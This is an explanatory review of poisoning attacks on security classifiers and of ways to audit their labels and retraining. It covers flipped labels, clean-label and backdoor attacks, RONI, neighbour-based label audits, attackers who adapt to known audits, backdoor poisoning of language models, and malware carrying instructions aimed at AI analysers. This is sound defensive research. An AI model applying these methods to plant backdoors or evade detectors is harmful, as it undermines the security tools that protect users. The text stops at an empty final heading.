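# Auditing the labelling and retraining of security classifiers for adversarial influence

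## How security classifiers are labelled, retrained and poisoned

A security classifier is a program that sorts emails, files or network connections into malicious and benign. Common examples are spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors. Most use machine learning. Engineers collect samples, give each a label such as spam, malicious or benign, and fit a statistical model to predict the labels of new samples. Because attackers keep changing their methods, operators regularly retrain the classifier, which means fitting a new version of the model on data that includes recently collected samples. Much of this recent data comes from strangers, and some comes from the attackers themselves. Poisoning means influencing a model by changing its training data or labels. Auditors check labels, training samples and new models to detect or limit poisoning.

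### From a suspicious file to the next model

Suppose someone uploads a Windows program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. A company that makes a malware detector receives the program in its feed, the incoming files from which it draws training data. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists VirusTotal, the archive VirusShare and the Google Play store among the usual sources, along with files that security products collect privately. Nobody can inspect all of these files by hand. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day.

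Software then turns the program into a list of numbers called features. Static analysis reads the file without running it and records details such as its text strings, its structure and the outside functions it imports. Dynamic analysis runs the program and watches its behaviour, which takes more resources, so most detectors rely on static features. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) uses a version of BODMAS, a public collection of Windows software, in which each file has 2,381 features.

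The program now needs a label. Once it is labelled, the company adds it to the older samples in the training set and fits a new model to all of them. The model scores each file and classifies those above a chosen threshold as malicious.

Before release, engineers test the new model on a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Some operators also maintain a golden set, a hand-checked holdout set that every new version must classify correctly to be released. If the training data contains samples newer than the test samples, the model has learned from data that would not have been available when the test samples appeared, and its results look better than they will in service. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this error temporal bias and credits TESSERACT, an evaluation framework, with formal rules against it.

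A model that passes runs on customers' computers or the company's own servers. Confirmed malware that it finds there goes back into the file collection, so the output of one version helps to train the next. If our uploaded program was malicious but was labelled "benign", the new model was trained on one wrong label. One wrong label in a large collection rarely matters, but it becomes a problem when somebody can supply many similar files that are also mislabelled.

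### Where labels come from

Email services collect labels from users who report messages as spam or not spam. Each account has a small influence on these labels, so someone with thousands of accounts can have a large one. Spammers were already trying to mislead Gmail's filter this way in 2017. Companies that detect malware rely more on antivirus votes. They count how many products on a service such as VirusTotal flag a file as malicious, and label the file malicious if the count reaches a cut-off. The makers of those products influence the result, as does an attacker who can craft files that several products misclassify.

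Human analysts give more careful verdicts, but there are few analysts. Yang and colleagues assume in most of their experiments that analysts can examine 500 files from a month's intake, which for BODMAS was 6,212 files. Influence over these labels therefore starts with which files are selected for review, because the rest never get an analyst's verdict. Analysts also make mistakes. A Microsoft research manager, quoted in Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, described several cases in which an automated agent contradicted a human expert and was right.

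An older model can label new files at almost no cost. Dolejš and colleagues built a pipeline in which three such models each examine a different aspect of a file (its byte distribution, its strings and libraries, or its structure), and the file enters the training set only if all three agree. An attacker can influence these labels without breaking into any system, by finding files that the older models misjudge. Those files then enter the training set with the wrong labels.

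Language models are the newest source of labels. Project Ire, the agent in the Help Net Security account, takes a program apart with reverse-engineering tools and writes a report with a verdict. It was tested on files that would normally have gone to skilled reverse engineers. According to 2025 figures in ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*, about nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a later case in which the agent analysed a backdoor program function by function with no help from a user.

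A file's author can influence this source directly, because the language model reads any text inside the file along with the code. In June 2025 an anonymous user uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, and Check Point Research found that it contained instructions addressed to an AI system. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes it as the first documented case of malware containing text meant to make a model classify it as benign. The attempt failed, so it is evidence that malware authors have started trying this, but it is little evidence of how often they would succeed.

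### Why retraining cannot stop

An operator could keep out poisoned samples by freezing the model and accepting no new data, but the model would then lose accuracy as its training samples age. The cause is drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives, with or without an attacker. Harmless software changes as programming languages, build tools and libraries change. Malware changes faster because its developers work to evade the detectors. *Trident* (2026) recounts how malware developers submit early drafts to public scanners, read the results and revise the code until no product flags it.

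The usual remedy is to have experts label a selection of new samples, add these to the training set and retrain the model. How often to do this depends on cost. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test detects drift. The last policy aims to produce fewer new models, which also leaves fewer to audit. However, an attacker who can trigger the drift alarm gains some control over when the next model appears, which is not possible with fixed intervals.

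### Measuring a classifier

A few standard measures show the effects of poisoning. The hypothetical release test below covers 10,000 files, including 20 from one malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code or authorship.

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| *of these, one family* | *19* | *1* | *20* |
| Benign files | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

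Recall is the share of truly malicious samples that the model flags, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign samples that the model wrongly flags, here 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. At that rate, a company that scans a million benign files a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily, which is why operators set strict thresholds. Accuracy, the share of all files that the model sorts correctly, is 98.6%.

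Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random malicious sample above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign files score 0.7 and 0.2, the malicious file ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. As a realistic example, the baseline detector of Dolejš and colleagues reached a recall of 94.7% and an AUROC of 0.992 on its holdout set, with a false-positive rate of 3.2% against a target of 0.5%.

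### How poison enters, and what it does

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) models an attacker who can alter up to *n* training samples, with one limit, ε, on changes to their features and another, ν, on changes to their labels. These limits can be used to define the main types of poisoning attack. When ε is zero, the attacker can only flip labels, which means giving samples the wrong label without changing their features. For example, a spammer might report 200 of his own messages as "not spam".

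Setting ν to zero leaves clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the samples but the labels are correct. For example, an attacker might take a harmless calculator program and add unusual but inactive content that also occurs in his malware. An analyst correctly labels the program benign. With enough such programs in the training set, the next model learns to associate the unusual content with harmless software. Yang and colleagues study this situation, assuming that the company labels every sample correctly and that the attacker can still contribute altered benign files because anyone can upload to the shared platforms.

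A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. If the content added to the calculator works as a trigger, the retrained model passes the attacker's malware when it contains that content and still flags it otherwise. A backdoor can enter through flipped labels or clean-label samples, because the term refers to what the model has learned, not to how the training data was poisoned.

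Dolejš and colleagues measured the effect of the label itself by adding disguised malware to a detector's training data, in an experiment on 12,500 files. When the malware was labelled benign, at a poison share of 2.85%, recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. They report that performance stayed stable when the same kind of malware was labelled correctly, but they do not give the figures. In the mislabelled run, the false-positive rate improved from 3.2% to 0.9% and AUROC hardly changed, remaining 0.992 after rounding, so an operator who watched only those two measures would have approved the retrained model. The model still ranked files about as well as before, but its threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, which probably explains much of the lost recall.

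The attack just described causes missed detections. Other attacks cause false alarms, making the model flag harmless material until customers stop trusting it or a competitor's product is blocked. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview drawn from Google's work against abuse, describes both kinds. Spammers tried to shift the filter in their own favour, while other groups filed false reports to get legitimate content penalised. An audit has to check for both missed detections and false alarms, because an attack that worsens one can improve the figures for the other. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a small detector built for quantum computers and found that relabelling attacks as benign reduced false alarms but let real attacks through. The damage came suddenly, as flipping 56 or 113 of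 the 1,134 attack labels let no attacks past, but flipping 170 let 38.7% past.

Attacks also differ in breadth. A broad attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input, which any competent release test should show. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as one malware family. In the table's example, if the retrained model misses all 20 files of the family, recall drops from 95% to 93.1% and accuracy from 98.6% to 98.41%. An engineer could easily attribute changes this small to chance. When an attack affects only its target, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than the target's share of the test data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) states this bound and illustrates it with a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples. Flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while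 overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

### Counting poison in numbers as well as shares

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the number of samples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Researchers had long described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which implied that a large training set was a defence in itself. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the data, a set ten times larger would require ten times as many poisoned samples. To test this assumption, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models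 received proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish to each training set, then checked whether the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

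The threshold of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and later experiments found different thresholds. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 across 161 training runs and saw no backdoor take hold below 750, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor survived later clean training but weakened sharply when they cut the poison to 2,500 documents.

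The poisoned share of the training data still matters for broad damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a language model became at predicting ordinary text as that share, ε, grew. This decline followed a power law, roughly *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depended on model size and training length.

It is less certain how far the near-constant result applies to security classifiers. Many malware detectors are sets of decision trees fitted to feature lists, which Souly and colleagues did not test. But a small number of poisoned samples can be enough to backdoor smaller classifiers. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to plant a backdoor while accuracy held at about 94.7%. A filter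 in the same work removed 99% of the poison but left 54 recordings, which is still a few dozen. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a classifier that detects malicious instructions to AI systems. Its recall on clean inputs stayed between 91% and 96% at every poison count tested, including those at which the trigger almost always worked.

A contributor cap limits the share of training data that one source may supply. A cap of 0.1% allows one source 1,000 samples in a training set of a million and 10,000 in a set of ten million. If the number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor stays about the same, the cap grows weaker every time the company collects more data, unless the company also sets an absolute maximum. The same reasoning weakens the advice in joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies (Australian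 Cyber Security Centre, May 2025) to add clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when these are few. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were few, and outnumbering them did not help.

### Four places to audit, and one persistent confusion

An audit can examine the label, the sample, the new model or the stored record. To audit a label, an operator gets a second label from another source, such as an analyst or a model trained on other data, and checks whether the two match. This can expose flipped labels but not clean-label poisoning, where the two will match because the original label is correct.

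Auditing a sample means checking whether the file itself looks odd, or whether adding it to the training set would do measurable harm. This can stop poison before it enters the model, but at half a million files a day, even a low rate of wrong rejections discards a lot of useful data. Engineers later test the combined effect of all the samples by running the new model on a holdout set or comparing its verdicts with those of the version in service. A holdout set without the trigger will not reveal a backdoor, though, and a single overall score can hide that the model has stopped detecting a malware family.

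A sample's provenance is the stored record of where the sample and its label came from, when, and who handled them. The 2025 joint guidance recommends keeping this record in an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger. After discovering a poisoned sample, the operator can use provenance to find everything else the same source supplied and retrain without it, but provenance does not show that a sample is poisoned.

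All four kinds of audit look for anomalies, which appear every day in this field. A new malware family, a software update that changes thousands of harmless programs and a poisoning campaign can all produce disagreeing labels, strange samples and a model that differs from its predecessor. As a rule of thumb, the joint guidance says that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule works for hurried attackers but fails against patient ones, who spread poisoning over many retraining rounds or plant it long before using it. Drift detectors do not reliably distinguish drift from poisoning either. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran one during poisoning attacks on a classifier for networks of connected devices, and only a small fraction of the detector's alarms coincided with poisoning.

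The confusion can even help the attacker. In the retraining scheme that Yang and colleagues examine, the company adds the samples that look least like its old data to the training set, because these improve an outdated model most. The company is therefore more likely to select a poisoned file that looks unfamiliar than one that looks ordinary.

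## Scoring single training examples: the SpamBayes filter and flipped image labels

An operator can audit training data by giving each sample a suspicion score and leaving the most suspicious samples out of the next retraining. One of the first tests of this idea, in 2008, scored each email by how much that one email harmed a small spam filter. An audit published in October 2026 scored photographs by how strongly each one's label disagreed with the labels of similar photographs. Both audits stopped some attacks almost completely and missed others, for reasons relevant to training malware detectors.

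### Measuring the harm done by one email

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from labelled emails how strongly each word suggests spam. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an outsider could make it useless by sending emails that each contained tens of thousands of common words. The filter's owner correctly labelled these emails as spam, so this was clean-label poisoning. After retraining, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and misclassified legitimate mail that contained them. When attack emails using a word list from Usenet discussion groups made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

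A second opinion on the labels would not have exposed these emails, so Nelson and colleagues measured the damage instead. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter without the message under test, trains it again with the message added, and counts the extra mistakes. The impact of a message *x* is the average over five random draws:

*I*(*x*) = (1/5) × Σ<sub>*i*=1…5</sub> [ *E*(*T<sub>i</sub>* + *x*, *V<sub>i</sub>*) − *E*(*T<sub>i</sub>*, *V<sub>i</sub>*) ]

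Here *T<sub>i</sub>* is a training set of 20 messages, *V<sub>i</sub>* is a validation set of 50 held-out messages, and *E*(*T*, *V*) is the number of messages in *V* that a filter trained on *T* gets wrong. Suppose the five filters make 6, 8, 5, 7 and 9 mistakes when trained without the message being tested, and 13, 15, 11, 14 and 17 when trained with it. The increases are 7, 7, 6, 7 and 8, so the impact, which is their average, is 7.0. If that is above the chosen threshold, the message stays out of the training set.

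The test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. Averaged over the five draws, adding an attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers therefore caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. This was possible because the training sets were tiny. One message among 21 is almost 5% of the data, whereas one among 10,000 would change the filter too little to measure.

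Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. In a larger test by the Berkeley group in 2010, RONI again rejected every dictionary email, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. RONI made training roughly a hundred times slower, because each message required several extra filters.

### Why the test missed attacks on one future message

RONI failed against what the Berkeley group called a focused attack. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to end up in the customer's spam folder could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam and sends the bid to the spam folder. With 100 such emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, the filter misclassified the targeted message 32% of the time, even though the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word in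 it.

The validation messages come from mail that has already arrived, so they don't include the bid. Few of them contain the rival's name or products, so training on the attack email barely changes how many mistakes the filter makes on them. In the 2010 test, RONI rejected 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he knew all of them. Even with RONI rejecting 25%, 79% of the targeted messages failed to reach the inbox as legitimate mail.

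*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reports the same weakness in a test of RONI on Drebin, an Android malware detector. To get one particular malicious app past Drebin, the attacker added features of that app, such as the permissions it requests, to harmless apps that kept their correct benign labels. The attack worked on half of its targets and needed 77 poisoned apps on average. RONI often ran out of time, and on the 97 successful attacks for which it finished, it detected no poisoned apps.

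Suciu and colleagues then adapted RONI to measure each sample's effect on the target itself. This version repaired only 15% of the attacks, because each poisoned app had only a slight effect on the target's verdict, and a test that adds one sample at a time can miss 77 apps that together change it. The adapted version also requires the defender to know already which sample the attacker wants misclassified, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. Operators rarely know this.

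Other researchers found problems with RONI even where the attack was broad. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports that, on models that predict a number instead of a class, RONI raised the error by 18.11% compared with no defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, questioned RONI's reliance on clean data. If the initial pool of messages already contains poison, RONI compares one poisoned filter with another. An operator with a large trusted pool could train on that pool alone. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adds that RONI needs many training runs for each reliable estimate and has no rule for choosing the small training sets.

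The computation RONI needs grows quickly with the size of the model. Suciu and colleagues did not run it on their image classifier, a neural network, because they would have had to train more than 50,000 networks. Researchers have since applied the idea to larger units than single samples. In federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and send in their changes, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes rejecting whole updates that raise the error on a validation set. This made the shared model adapt more slowly to new data, which can at first look as harmful as poison. That is a serious drawback for a malware detector that is retrained because malware changes.

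### Checking a label against its neighbours

Label flipping allows a kind of audit that takes less work, because the sample itself is genuine. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested such audits on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and deer. It used an attack called FLIP, from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), in which the attacker flips 1,500 labels, 3% of the total, and leaves every photograph unchanged.

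The label flips plant a backdoor whose trigger is a faint wave pattern laid over a photograph. No training photograph contains the pattern, so an auditor who inspected the photographs for tampering would find nothing. The attacker chooses the flips so that training on them changes the model roughly as training on photographs with the pattern would. When the goal was to have trucks classified as deer, the model classified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

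Dey and Islam looked for the flipped labels by comparing each photograph with similar ones. A neural network first turns every photograph into a list of features, and photographs with similar features count as neighbours. The neighbour-disagreement score of photograph *i* is the share of its *k* nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own:

*d*(*i*) = (neighbours of *i* with a different label) / *k*

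In most of their experiments *k* is 20. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the flipped label "cat", and of its 20 nearest neighbours, 17 are labelled "dog", one "horse" and two "cat". Eighteen of the 20 labels differ from "cat", so the score is 0.9. With the correct label "dog", the same photograph would score 3/20, or 0.15. The simplest rule deletes every photograph that scores above 0.5, meaning that most of its neighbours have a different label.

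The prototype score compares a photograph with class averages instead of individual neighbours:

*p*(*i*) = max<sub>*c*</sub> *s*(*i*, *c*) − *s*(*i*, *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *s*(*i*, *c*) is the similarity between the photograph's features and the average features of all photographs labelled *c*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the photograph's own label. If the mislabelled dog has a similarity of 0.80 to the average "dog" and 0.65 to the average "cat", its score is 0.15. A photograph scores zero if it fits its own label best, as about 92% did. Flipped labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam also tested a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from the class average and then recomputes the average.

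### Features that never saw the labels

Both scores need features, and the model that the operator has just trained turned out to be a poor source of them, though it is the obvious one. With label flips that made dogs pass as cats, the neighbour score reached an AUROC of only 0.546 on the poisoned model's own features, barely better than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.967 when Dey and Islam kept the photographs, labels and score the same but took the features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

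The poisoned model's features don't work for this audit because the model was trained on the labels being audited. Training adjusts the features until a dog labelled "cat" lies among the cats. The mislabelled dog in the example might then have 16 neighbours labelled "cat", and its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.2.

Another possible explanation was that a small classifier produces worse features than a large general model. To test this, Dey and Islam trained the same small network on the correct labels and used its features to audit the flipped ones. The AUROC was 0.995, so the small network could produce good features, and fitting the wrong labels had spoiled the earlier ones. This control cannot serve as a defence, because an operator who had the correct labels would not need an audit.

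The training set has 48,500 correct labels, so an AUROC of 0.546 means that about 22,000 of them rank above the average flipped label. At 0.967 the number is about 1,600, and at 0.995 it is about 240. Even the audit with DINOv2 features therefore ranks more correct labels above the average flipped label than there are flipped labels in the whole set.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss of signal with ordinary human mistakes. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 39.4% of the sampled labels wrong, a majority vote of neighbours disagreed with 45.0% of the labels after two passes through the training data. After 40 passes, when the model had learned almost all of the wrong labels, the vote disagreed with only 9.0%. An operator who used the finished model to estimate the error rate would have missed most of the errors.

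Independent features help only audits that compare a sample with its label. Activation clustering ignores individual labels and looks for a separate group of samples inside each class. In the class that dogs were meant to join, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The separate group existed only in the poisoned model's features, because only that model had learned the backdoor.

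### Judging an audit by the retrained model

A high detection score is useful only if the next model is safer, so Dey and Islam deleted the photographs that each audit flagged, trained a new model on the rest, and measured how often the trigger still worked. They mainly compared the audits with SPECTRE, which examines each class in the poisoned model's features and removes the samples that deviate most from the class's typical pattern. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* had reported that FLIP got past two other defences almost completely, while SPECTRE removed the flipped samples.

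| Attack | Audit | Photographs deleted | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks pass as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs pass as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The trimmed prototype audit, which used DINOv2 features, did better on every measure, but on dogs and cats it still left a working backdoor. It reduced attack success to 24.3%, whereas a complete repair would have reduced it to about 6%, because a model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of the dogs with the pattern for cats.

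SPECTRE's main drawback is how much correctly labelled data it deletes. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled photographs, while the trimmed prototype audit deleted 69. In the dog attack, SPECTRE did not reach 90% even after deleting half of every class. The comparison assumes that the defender does not know which class the attacker has targeted. When Dey and Islam specified the class for SPECTRE, it performed about as well as the prototype audit on dogs and cats.

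They also tested Confident Learning, the standard method for finding accidental label errors. It trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every sample has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. A sample is suspect if the model confidently predicts a class other than its label. To keep the comparison fair, each audit in the next table used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 photographs from the dog attack.

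| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest AUROC produced the safest model. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of photographs that no operator would delete, whereas the deletions affect only the top 5%. The trimmed prototype score placed more of the flipped labels at the very top, so the deletions removed more of the poison, but it placed some of the others far down the list, which reduced its AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.727 for the trimmed prototype and 0.353 for Confident Learning.

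The number of flipped labels the audit misses also matters. In the truck attack, the neighbour audit caught 91.3% of the 1,500 flipped labels, which left about 130, and attack success fell to 8.6%. In the dog attack it caught 67.7%, which left about 485, and attack success was 53.6%. These results roughly fit the experiments in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, where 150 flips produced an attack success of 12.4% and 500 flips produced 87.2%. An audit that catches two-thirds of the flipped labels can still leave enough for a working backdoor.

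A variant of the neighbour score ranked the flipped labels slightly better than the original but left slightly more attack success, 56.9% against 53.6%. This reversal could be chance, because repeated training runs of the prototype audit varied by about 2.5 points. The reversal between Confident Learning and the trimmed prototype, a gap of more than 40 points, is far too large to be chance.

An operator cannot fully judge audits this way. Dey and Islam could measure attack success because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. An operator with a suspicious feed sees only the accuracy of its new model. In the dog attack, accuracy was almost the same after Confident Learning (90.6%) as after the neighbour audit (90.5%), although the two models' backdoors differed in strength. The operator can still compare audits in advance by staging an attack on a copy of its data, but the result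 applies only to similar attacks.

The audit adds little computation to training. Extracting DINOv2 features from all 50,000 photographs took under five minutes on one graphics processor, and computing the prototype scores took a tenth of a second. The whole process, including the final retraining, required 1.08 times as much computation as training the model once. SPECTRE required twice as much as a single training run because the operator must train a poisoned model before the audit can start.

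### An attacker who knows the score

In the experiments above, the attacker ignored the audit. Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who had their scoring code, their DINOv2 features and the deletion threshold. This attacker flipped only labels that would score below a chosen limit. On dogs and cats, the prototype audit, which had worked best against the attacker who ignored it, was now the easiest to evade. It caught 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same flips.

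The neighbour score is harder to evade because few photographs can be relabelled without conflicting with their neighbours. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that evaded the prototype score but only five that evaded the neighbour score. Dogs and cats offer unusually many opportunities, since 265 dog photographs already had at least half of their neighbours labelled "cat" and the neighbour rule would not have flagged them if they were relabelled "cat". No truck photograph had that many neighbours labelled "deer", which helps explain why the audit stopped the truck attack so thoroughly.

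There is little evidence that counting such photographs in advance would tell an operator whether an audit will work. Across four pairs of classes, attack success after the prototype audit was 0.2% for the one pair with a count of zero, and between 24.3% and 24.6% for the pairs with counts of 72, 82 and 265. The count distinguished zero from more than zero but did not predict how much of the attack would remain. Computing it also requires correct labels.

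Switching to a different audit did not defeat an attacker who had prepared for the prototype score. An audit by neighbours caught 45.0% of the flips and an audit by prototypes caught 28.4%, yet attack success after retraining was similar, at 22.2% and 24.2%. Deletion had lowered it by only four to five points in either case, so the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even before any deletion, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. Most of the protection thus came from restricting which labels the attacker could safely flip. An attacker who could also choose the new labels might succeed more often, because the one in the experiment could choose only which photographs to relabel.

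### From photographs to malware

Dey and Islam tested one image collection, one type of network, one working trigger and one number of flips. They consider the choice of images the most important limitation. DINOv2 had never seen the CIFAR-10 labels, but it had learned from a vast number of similar pictures. A simple neighbour vote on its features identifies the right class 96.3% of the time, so the audit used a model that could already tell dogs from cats.

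A malware detector would need a similar model for programs, one that places programs with similar behaviour close together even when their authors have disguised the code. The model would need to have learned this from something other than the antivirus labels under audit. Unlike the FLIP attacker, malware authors supply the samples as well as influencing the labels. An author can make a malicious program resemble harmless ones, so that its neighbours support a false benign label. The Drebin attack was clean-label poisoning, so a label audit would find no wrong labels.

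*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) is the closest large test on app data. It covered 870,514 Android apps and used weaker features, taken from the store listing, such as permissions, downloads and the time since the last update. The model was supposed to predict which apps Google would remove for breaking its rules, but each label recorded only whether the app had disappeared from the store. No attacker was involved, but an app that its developer had withdrawn still had a misleading label, as did a spam app that Google had not yet caught.

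The neighbour check flagged 27% of all apps, compared with about 6% of the photographs in the truck attack. Removing the flagged apps from the training set lowered the new model's AUROC from 0.791 to 0.785. Two other detectors did no better, and even removing only the apps that all three had flagged did not help. Where good and bad apps have similar listings, an app whose label differs from its neighbours' is often hard to classify rather than mislabelled.

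Dobles Montalvan and colleagues nevertheless found signs that some of the flagged labels were wrong. They compared the flags with the verdicts of VirusTotal and Quark Engine, a tool that rates the risk of Android apps. Under the strictest criterion, flagged apps were less than half as common as expected among removed apps that both services considered suspicious. A model they trained only on apps flagged by all three detectors had an AUROC of 0.25, which means its predictions were mostly backwards. This is weaker evidence, because two of the detectors had selected apps whose labels contradicted their features. A model trained on such apps will tend to make reversed predictions whether or not the labels are wrong.

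This case also shows a limit of judging an audit by the retrained model. The test labels came from the same store records as the training labels and contained the same kinds of error. If cleaning had made the model better at recognising rule-breaking apps, some of its correct answers would have counted as mistakes. Retraining is a fair test only when the holdout set has better labels than the training set. *AndroTruth* (2025) offers one way to get better labels for Android malware, by taking family labels from experts' technical reports instead of automated tools.

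Confident Learning has a related weakness when many labels are wrong in the same way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found that models trained on the collection had learned its systematic errors and predicted the same wrong labels with high confidence. Establishing the error rate required human review. Security data carries the same risk. If most antivirus products mislabel a group of programs, a model trained on their votes will learn the error too. Attackers can also cause such errors. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studies how harmless Android apps with spoofed antivirus labels affect malware detectors trained on them.

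The method of Li and colleagues may help where no independent features exist. It uses gradients, which describe how each training sample would change the model's parameters. Once a model has learned a wrong label, the gradient becomes very small, but its pattern across the network still resembles that of the true class. The method gives the sample its most plausible alternative label and flags it if the pattern then fits better. On the noisiest human labels, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the model had learned nearly all the errors, while methods based on the size of the prediction error reached at most 0.76.

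Retraining without the flagged samples gave an average accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 90.3% for cleaning with Confident Learning, and did not require the four extra training runs that Confident Learning needs. However, the average AUROC on text was only 0.723, and the method often missed confusions between similar classes, which are the ones an informed attacker would choose. Li and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. The method also needs a neural network, so it would not work on the many malware detectors built from decision trees.

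Deleting suspicious samples also harms malware detectors because it removes a larger share of samples from rare families. In *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied Android malware collections in which one family had 1,530 samples and another had 14. A model learns a family of 14 slowly and predicts its labels poorly at first, even when those labels are correct. An audit that treats large prediction errors as signs of wrong labels can therefore remove much of the detector's training data on a new or unusual threat.

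Zhang and colleagues kept the suspicious samples but replaced their labels with ones predicted by the model, giving the new labels less influence in rare families. Disguised code often causes antivirus products to assign the wrong family. In a test where 30% of the samples had disguised code, Zhang and colleagues' system identified the correct family for 87.1% of all samples and 78.4% of those from rare families. The wrong labels in this test came from disguised code, not from flips chosen to plant a backdoor. Dey and Islam suggest relabelling as a next step against deliberate flips, but tested only deletion.

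## Comparing a new model with the old one: Gmail and Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine

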